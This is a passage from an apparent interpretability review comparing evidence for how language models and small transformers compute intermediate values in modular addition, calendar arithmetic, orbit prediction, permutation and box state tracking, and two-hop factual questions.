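Later work disputes the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the MLP neurons in each network by frequency and studied the inputs to each group. These inputs should form a circle with one point for each sum under the Clock algorithm, and a filled disc under the Pizza algorithm. They found a disc in both networks, with two directions explaining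 more than 99% of the variance. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is strong evidence that both kinds of network give their MLPs mostly the same input. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the computation is the same, since their output scores depend on a − b to very different degrees. The remaining 1% of the variance could also matter, because Lampinen and colleagues showed that networks can rely on quantities that explain little variance. Removing everything outside the disc from the Clock network would test whether it does.

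McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency similarly favours a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one in every set. The sets are only approximate because the frequencies need not divide the modulus.

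Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends on how detailed the description of the method is. The Clock and the Pizza are the same method if the intermediates are the sets of candidates, but they differ if the intermediates include the vector that reaches the MLP. Researchers should choose the level of description before testing, because otherwise they can always reinterpret a failed test of a detailed description as a success for a vaguer one.

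### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters each. On all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The researchers first studied how GPT-J represents single numbers. Using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, they found patterns in the hidden states that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also found a direction along which the hidden states increase steadily with the number. They therefore described the hidden state for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, these quantities would trace a helix, the shape of a spring, so the researchers called the full version a helix too. They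 included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

These waves are weak evidence on their own. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods in many kinds of language model, in older word vectors, and in counts of how often each number appears in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on the same 10 billion tokens. Linear probes recovered a number's last digit well from the transformer's embeddings but performed at chance on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave of period 10.

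A network's representation of numbers can contain a wave of period 10 even if the last digit can't be recovered from it. For example, if a network stored only the sum of a number's two digits, that value would have a wave of period 10, but 27, 36 and 45 would all be stored as 9, so no probe could recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues did find that the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are almost perfectly readable in models with up to 671 billion parameters, but this is evidence only that the models encode the remainders, not that they use them to add.

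Kantamneni and Tegmark went further and patched the helix into GPT-J. They first fitted it to the hidden states by regression, which makes it a kind of reverse probe. Then they changed the first number in a prompt, for example from 17 + 25 to 40 + 25, and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's prediction for 17. They measured how much this raised the score (logit) of the original answer, 42. For comparison, they inserted the real hidden state for 17 or its nine largest principal components. The table gives each method's gain at its best layer.

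| Task | Full hidden state | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full hidden state's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing all of it. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses periodic codes of its inputs when it adds.

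Principal components are a weaker baseline than they seem, because the directions of greatest variance need not be the ones the network uses. The helix still did worse than this baseline on three of the six tasks. The last of these is the most informative because the model only has to repeat a, so the helix is missing something in the hidden state that matters for naming the number.

### What a helix for the answer can show

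Next, the researchers examined the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A helix for the sum a + b described the hidden state there well. At some layers, inserting this nine-number fit restored the answer better than inserting 27 principal components. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that all three models use the Clock, because the Clock's central step is to compute the helix for a + b.

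But a + b is the answer, so it is not an intermediate in the sense of the four criteria. Any method that writes its answer in the model's usual code for numbers would produce the same helix, including the Pizza, a lookup table of memorised sums, and a digit-by-digit method whose result the network re-encodes. The patching experiment shows that later layers can use a helix for a + b, but it cannot show how the network obtained it.

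A better test would look for an intermediate value that differs between the methods. If a model uses the Pizza, the strength of the period-10 circle should depend on a − b. The circle should be at full strength for 17 + 17 and vanish for 17 + 12, because a difference of 5 puts the two numbers on opposite sides of the circle. If the model uses the Clock, the strength should be the same for both sums. A researcher could also look for the products of cosines and sines that the Clock requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models compute these products but say they could not isolate the step.

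Their study of GPT-J's components narrows down where the step happens. They divided the work into stages:

- **Moving the numbers.** Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for most of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these copied the helices for a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
- **Building the sum.** The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 read mainly the codes for a and b, and a helix for a + b described their outputs increasingly well.
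- **Writing the answer.** The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read mainly the code for a + b and raised the score of the right answer directly.

The researchers also modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. With all other neurons disabled, the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance that the real inputs did.

This evidence shows periodic codes going into the middle MLPs and a periodic code for the sum coming out, which makes a method that never combines periodic codes unlikely. It does not favour the Clock over the Pizza, though, because a neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b receives the kind of input that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in both types of small network. The multiplication or the doubling would have to happen afterwards, inside the MLP.

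The MLP can hide a lot of computation. Even for the one-layer Pizza networks, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running every possible input through the MLP, but did not explain how the neurons did it. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the 2024 paper found that the neurons together approximate an integral.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit a periodic code. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A model that reads its answer partly from a circle of period 10 would easily confuse numbers that differ by 10. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is when forgetting to carry would produce them.

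The evidence for the Clock is weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. A helix for a + b had a smaller effect there than in the other two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses additional methods. They suggest that this may be due to its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two different readings of the hidden state.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along that line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still allows a typical error of about 1.6, so a code can be too imprecise for the task even when its probe score looks nearly perfect.

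### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had proposed a different account a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers.

When Llama3-8B is given 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron favoured even results and a third favoured results with a remainder of 3 after division by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 would satisfy all three rules. Another rule that narrowed the range could then single out 158, so the model could reach the answer without any single neuron computing the subtraction.

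To find such neurons, the researchers patched activations from one problem into another. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers then drew up a list of rule types by inspecting neurons, and a program that compared each neuron's activity with the list matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. This figure is hard to interpret because there is no estimate of how many neurons a flexible list of rules would match by chance, and because the categories, as the researchers acknowledge, reflect human ideas.

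The knock-out experiments are better evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell more on problems to which that type's rule applied than on others. On the relevant problems it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They also chose neurons separately for each problem, using only the rules that should apply to its numbers and answer. Disabling these neurons lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply. Both results held up against a control, so the rules help predict which neurons matter for which problems.

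The same pattern appeared at every Pythia checkpoint examined from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each one, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The rules therefore don't seem to have replaced an earlier method, at least after step 23,000.

Replacing a rule would be a sharper test than removing it, as with w in the regression models. In the example, replacing "even" with "odd" should make the model favour an odd number close to 158.

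### Do the two accounts conflict?

The heuristic and algorithmic accounts of addition conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different parts of the network. A neuron that responds when the sum has a remainder of 3 after division by 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' list, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account it responds to one direction on the circle of period 5. Combining remainders with a rough range is also close to McCracken and colleagues' version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, so a set of rules can implement an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

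The accounts differ over whether the rules are related. If the model has one algorithm, neurons with the same period should work together to produce the correct angle for any sum. If the rules are unrelated, there is no reason to expect this. Nikankin and colleagues did not test for such cooperation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the neurons' inputs without establishing how their outputs combine. Later research on Llama's answers to calendar questions provides more direct evidence.

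### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The model represents months on a circle, so it could instead have moved six steps around that circle from August. These questions are a much better test case than ordinary addition, because 14 is an intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and moving around the circle would not compute it.

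They used distributed alignment search to find where the last position held the month in the question, the number of months to add, and the answer. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input separately with over 95% accuracy. After that MLP, accuracy for swapping the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The same change occurred at that MLP for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

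The crucial experiments transferred hidden states between tasks. The researchers took the part of the hidden state that held the answer to 6 + 8 and inserted it into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

The researchers also tested the reverse transfer. When they inserted the hidden state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer as successes, this worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. They suggest the model may answer 114 because sums of months are too small to have a hundreds digit, so the inserted state doesn't specify one.

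A network that moved around a circle of twelve months would represent sums of 9 and 21 identically, since both lead to September. Llama represented them differently, and inserting the two hidden states into an addition problem produced different numbers. On questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", inserting the hidden state into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June.

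Alignment search can find parasite features, and earlier work found an apparent one for carrying in Llama's two-digit addition. This is less of a worry here because Feucht and colleagues trained each alignment on one task, with that task's answers as the targets, and then used it to predict answers in another. A parasite feature that only produced months would not be expected to produce 14 in an addition problem.

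The same study identifies 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, that write mainly to the part of the hidden state that holds the sum. Disabling them reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle.

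This evidence supports both accounts. Two of the neurons handle parity, with one active when both inputs are even and the other when one is even and one is odd. Each looks like a heuristic, and disabling the pair moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. But the neurons in a group together produce a single angle, so calling them one addition mechanism seems more accurate than calling them a bag of heuristics.

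The study also comes closer to finding the products that the Clock requires. Each gated neuron multiplies two readings. For calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends on the month or hour in the question and the other on the number to add. In ordinary addition, both readings mix the two numbers in all 28 neurons, so it is less clear what the neurons multiply.

Some of the evidence is less convincing. The researchers used probes trained on addition to push the model towards a chosen sum in calendar questions. This worked only when the pushes were ten times as large as the natural values, which may have created unnatural hidden states. The 28 neurons also do worse when both numbers are large, so some neurons with long periods are probably missing from the set. The researchers did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and they examined only one model.

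### Several methods in one network

Some networks may not fit either description, because a network can hold several methods and use whichever suits the problem. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on a task designed to prevent the use of number codes. Each sequence lists up to 200 facts such as "kc = f", each giving the result of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition on a clock. Each sequence assigns letters to the elements at random, so "k" has no fixed meaning and the network has to work out the answer from the other facts.

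The researchers listed five methods that could solve such problems:

1. Copy the answer from an identical fact earlier in the sequence.
2. Copy it from the reversed fact, since kc often equals ck.
3. Find the identity element, which acts like 0 in addition, and return the other element.
4. Eliminate answers that have already appeared with the same first or second element, as in a row or column of a Sudoku.
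5. Chain several facts together with the associative law, (xy)z = x(yz).

Several of these methods may give the right answer in a random sequence, so the researchers built a set of test sequences for each method. These sequences contain the facts the method needs and leave out facts that would allow copying. On sequences with 50 facts, the network scored 97% to 100% for every method except the associative law, where it scored 60%.

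They also wrote programs for the five methods and counted how many problems these could solve when copying was impossible. Averaged over sequence lengths, the programs solved 84.7% and the network 87.3%. The five methods probably leave more of the network's success unexplained than this 2.6-point gap, because 16.9 points of the programs' total came from the associative law, which the network had only partly learned.

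The network could be accurate on these sequences without using the methods that solve them, so the researchers also tested four of the methods with interventions. When they patched one attention head from a sequence that allowed copying into one that did not, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. When they added a false copy of a fact, the same head promoted both the true and the false answer, as expected if it copies.

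They tested the identity method in a similar way, by pushing the hidden state towards its usual value for problems with an identity element. The network then favoured both letters in the question equally. When they also inserted a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, the network suppressed that letter and chose the other.

For elimination, they looked for separate parts of the hidden state that held the group's members and the answers already ruled out. When they swapped the part for group members between two sequences, the model gave the answer they had predicted 99.8% of the time. This answer combined the members from one sequence with the ruled-out answers from the other, so the model could not have produced it by copying an answer.

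Researchers studying addition in language models could borrow this approach by using problems that only one proposed method can solve and edits that make the methods give different answers. The network's success with letters also shows that a transformer can learn arithmetic without periodic number codes. These codes may be common in language models because written numbers mean the same thing from one text to the next.

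### Larger models and longer numbers

Most of these experiments use short problems in which the model reads each number as a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 (8B and 70B), OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B process different digit positions along separate pathways. This is expected for Gemma, which reads numbers digit by digit, but more surprising for Llama and OLMo, which have single tokens for numbers such as "147", so the separation must arise inside the network. The period-10 circle encodes exactly the last digit, so it may be part of that digit's pathway.

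To add longer numbers, a model has to combine several tokens, so a helix for numbers below 100 is not enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the large commercial models of 2025 it tested all did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two types of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model shifted one number by some places before adding. In the other, it carried when two digits added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10.

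The carrying errors were largely consistent with the same small chance of failure at each borderline carry. If that chance were 1%, a sum with 50 such carries would be correct about 60% of the time. This pattern suggests that the models add long numbers piece by piece, unlike GPT-J, whose errors on two-digit sums showed no clear link to carrying. But this evidence comes only from the models' answers, and several internal methods could produce the same errors.

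## Models that predict well without the expected intermediate: orbits, state tracking and two-step questions

A language model that adds must at least produce the sum internally. In other tasks, a network can predict well even though tests find no sign of the intermediate variable a physicist or programmer would expect, or find a different one.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In Newton's mechanics, a star pulls on a planet with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The force determines how the planet's velocity changes. A network that predicts orbits this way has to compute the force, or the acceleration it causes, at every step.

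In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On held-out systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

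The researchers then trained the network further (fine-tuned it) to output the force. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each sample, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) or sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and never found Newton's. As a check, they predicted the force with a simple rule that uses the true masses, positions and velocities to look up the two most similar known cases. The same search on those predictions found Newton's formula every time.

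The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from its positions. A planet much lighter than its star follows the same orbit whatever its own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer the true force at two moments of each test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. Symbolic regression on the forces from that network still gave an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r).

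### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test, the inductive-bias probe. It examines how a network generalizes when it learns a new task from very little data.

In one of their simpler tasks, a marker starts at the left end of a line of five positions, and the network reads its moves (left, right or stay). "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and collected its labels for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. If the network organises sequences by the marker's final position, it should give those two sequences the same label every time.

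The probe produces two scores, each scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. R-IB measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. D-IB measures how well the network separates sequences that end in different states. The researchers also ran the probe on networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board.

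| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Each trained network's top predicted move was legal at least 99.6% of the time in both tasks. But in Othello, the trained transformer grouped sequences by board no better than one that started from random weights.

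For orbits, the state is six numbers: the two masses and the planet's relative position and velocity. The researchers used a random weighted sum of these numbers as the label and again fine-tuned 100 copies. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The inductive-bias probe trains the network itself and uses only its outputs, so it does not depend on how the network stores the state. An ordinary probe reads the hidden states of an unchanged network. On Othello networks, for example, ordinary probes give different results depending on whether the researcher labels the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

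The new probe can miss something the network computes, because fine-tuning may not reuse it. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello transformer to predict whether black or white had more pieces. It reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for an untrained one, so it must have held useful information about the board despite its low probe scores. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a network lacks an intermediate than a failed edit would be.

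The networks seem to group sequences by which moves are legal next. The Othello transformer was worse at separating two boards that allowed the same moves (0.46) than two that allowed different ones (0.63). A transformer can access all the earlier moves at every step, so its latest hidden state needs only enough information for the next prediction. A recurrent network has to carry the state forward, which may be why the LSTM did better on the line task.

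### Curve-fitting or force

A network doesn't need to compute the gravitational force to predict orbits perfectly. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a network could similarly fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with computing the force.

Liu and colleagues first looked for faults in the original set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own learned vector, so neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. This made small errors build up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, so they added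 random noise to the earlier positions during training.

These changes alone did not produce a precise encoding of the force. Limiting how many earlier positions the transformer could attend to had the largest effect. The table gives the best R² of a linear probe at any layer.

| Positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

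Two positions were chosen because Newton's law determines acceleration. Over a short step Δt, the next position is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus Δt² times the acceleration. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1 with Δt = 0.2, in units where the acceleration is 1/r². If it has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), the acceleration is (−1, 0) and the rule gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

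The network with 100 positions was the more accurate of the two, so the ellipse method performed better. Someone who chose between them by prediction error would have discarded the one that encodes the force best. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force method would work better in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

According to the lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, the network with the added assumptions "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces". The evidence is weaker than that, because it comes only from linear probes. Every simulated star had the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the current position, and two positions are also enough to determine the ellipse. Both networks could therefore compute both sets of quantities, which would explain why even the lower scores are about 0.9. For circular orbits of the sizes in this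 dataset, a linear probe on the raw coordinates would predict one component of the force with an R² of only about 0.28. The networks clearly do some nonlinear computation, but an untrained network might do part of it as well.

Editing the encoded acceleration would be a much better test. In the example above, halving it should move the predicted x coordinate from 0.980 to 1.000 if the network uses the force, and should have no effect if the network continues an ellipse. Until someone tries this, the conclusion that the long-context network uses another method depends on the encoding criterion alone.

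### Two ways to track a shuffle

Many tasks require a network to track something that changes, such as the pieces in a game or the variables in a program. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a simple version. The network reads up to 100 reorderings of three or five objects and must give the resulting order after each one. The obvious intermediate variable is the order after every earlier step, but a network can reach the answer in other ways.

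| Method | Intermediate | What the tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The order after each step | Each layer adds one more step |
| Parallel (for three objects) | Running totals that do not need a step-by-step pass | All lengths solved after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | The combined effect of blocks of 2, 4, 8, … reorderings | Each layer doubles the length solved |
| Parity-associative | The parity of the order, then the rest by blocks | Parity readable early at every length, the rest doubling with each layer |

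The associative method works because reorderings can be combined in any grouping, such as (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄), as long as they stay in sequence. Seven layers are enough for 100 reorderings, since 2⁷ = 128, while a sequential method would need about 100 layers.

The last method differs because it uses parity. Any reordering can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given reordering is either always even or always odd. Going from ABC to BAC takes one swap, while going from ABC to BCA takes two. A network only has to count the odd reorderings, in any sequence, to find the parity of the final order. For three objects, parity narrows the six possible orders to three.

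Li and colleagues distinguished the methods with probes and a form of activation patching. They ran the network on two series that differed only in the first reordering, then copied the hidden states for the first t positions, at one layer, from one run into the other. In a series of eight, if the network combines blocks, the effect of the first reordering reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two, and position 8, the last, after three. From then on, copying only earlier positions does not change the prediction. If the network computes parity separately, the last position already has the parity after a few layers. Copying the earlier positions then restores the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong.

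Each trained model showed either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. The two kinds of test always agreed on which, and the researchers found no evidence for the sequential or parallel methods. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd reorderings. In one such model for three objects, the two clearest heads did so at 90% and 86% of the series lengths tested, while no head in an associative model for three objects exceeded 4%.

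Changing the order of the fine-tuning data could change which method a pretrained model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative method and the parity method. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they were pretrained and the parity method if they were not. Training a model to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity method. The difference matters in practice because models that learned the associative method generally stayed accurate on longer series.

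Li and colleagues describe these patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for each method. Patching whole hidden states shows where information about the first reordering is, but not that the hidden state holds the combined effect of a block. A sharper test could use two blocks with the same effect, such as swapping A and B twice and swapping B and C twice, which both leave the order unchanged. If the hidden state holds only the combined effect, replacing one block's hidden state with the other's should not change the answer.

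### Partial states

A network can also track part of the intermediate and guess the rest. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on similar tasks with series of 100 reorderings. The networks were exact only on short series. On longer series with three objects, their accuracy was 33.3% when they got the parity right, as expected if they tracked parity and guessed among the three orders that share it. With four objects, parity leaves 12 possible orders, and accuracy was about 8.3%, or one in 12.

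A network can also learn a class other than parity. When the researchers used only the 12 even reorderings of four objects, which all have the same parity, the network learned to sort them into three classes of four. It chose the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact order 24.98% of the time. Linear probes recovered the class but were close to chance at identifying the order within it.

Shuffling the earlier part of a series hardly changed these networks' predictions. Zhang and Li proved that no method that ignores the sequence of the reorderings can exceed this kind of accuracy on long random series. The networks track the part of the order that does not depend on that sequence, so a researcher who tested only for the full order would wrongly conclude that they track nothing.

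Zhang and Li's most thorough test of whether networks use the state they encode was on recurrent networks that tracked the even reorderings of five objects. Partway through training, these networks tracked where two of the objects were, which leaves a class of three possible orders. In most of the networks, three directions of the hidden state held this information. Zhang and Li replaced the components along those directions with ones from another series of reorderings, then continued both runs with the same further reorderings. For the next 50 steps, the predictions matched the other series' class 90.0% to 99.9% of the time. Swapping all the remaining directions instead left the original class in place at least 89.1% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, because the inserted state kept updating correctly. But it comes from recurrent networks, and the swaps were made during training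 rather than in finished models.

### Boxes and their contents

Pretrained language models seem to use a looser method when the states are described in ordinary English. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and instructions to add, remove or move objects, then asked what one box contained. The expected intermediate is a record of every box's contents, updated after each instruction.

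They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the last word of the question. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while probes for whether an object was in the box in question scored nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Other probes easily detected whether the text had mentioned an object, so the low scores do not reflect a general failure of the probes. They also found no sign that the model worked through the instructions one layer at a time. It apparently gathers the relevant facts only when the question arrives.

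A probe for whether an object had been removed was more accurate at the box number than at the object's name. But erasing the information the probe used at the box number had no effect on the removed object, whereas erasing it at the object's name in early layers made the model list the object again. The model therefore marks the object as removed, without tying the mark to a box.

Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that the standard test could not reveal. For example, they predicted that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model would wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3's contents. They tested three such situations and tried to repair the errors by erasing the removal mark.

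| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: errors | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed from a box it is not in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold an object of the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed and then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

This is unusually good evidence for a claim about a model's method, because the experiments inside the network predicted new errors. The larger model made fewer of these errors, and almost none when an object was put back, so it probably has a better mechanism.

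The box task may also not require step-by-step tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates problems in which each update writes a known value from harder ones in which variables interact. The box instructions name both the object and the box, so the last valid instruction about an object determines where it is. The result of a reordering, in contrast, depends on the starting order.

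### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. It could also associate Dallas directly with Austin, because the two names often occur together. Finding the intermediate, Texas, in the model's hidden states would be weak evidence that it uses the two-step method, since a mention of Dallas may lead the model to represent Texas whether or not its answer depends on it.

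Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this at Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable copy of the model, in which 30 million features, each active on few inputs, replace the neurons. They traced which features influenced the answer and grouped them under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then changed these groups in the original model:

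- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same question about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

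The last edit intervenes on the intermediate in the sense of the fourth criterion. The question about Dallas doesn't mention "Sacramento", so general damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce that answer. The model therefore uses the two-step method for this question.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a direct route from Dallas to Austin "coexists alongside" the two-step route through Texas, so the model uses both. Swapping Texas for another place inside the model does not measure how much each route contributes to the unedited answer. The size of edit needed to change the answer could serve as a rough measure of the direct route's strength, because a weak edit would still give "Austin" if that route were strong. In their experiments, replacing Texas with places that are not US states needed larger edits, but they attribute this to those places fitting the circuit less naturally.

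*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can answer a question in two steps, but not how often it does.

### Tests that exclude shortcuts

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that performance on multi-step questions drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct associations. It also describes a study in which a hidden representation of the middle answer tended to appear when the model reasoned in steps but not when it used a shortcut.

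A simple check is to ask about each step separately. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses a multilingual dataset with questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", along with separate questions about his citizenship and the capital of Canada. If a model answers the full question correctly but gets his citizenship wrong, it probably used an association or guessed. A model that answers all three correctly may have combined the two facts or used an association.

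Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further and excluded questions whose first and last items might have occurred together in the training data. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States because her name often appears near it, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. The filter depends on knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders can only estimate for commercial models.

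Invented facts avoid that problem, because a model cannot have memorised an association between the question and its answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. The successes are good evidence of a two-step method, but the failures are harder to interpret, since a model may store facts from brief fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared many times in its training in different contexts.

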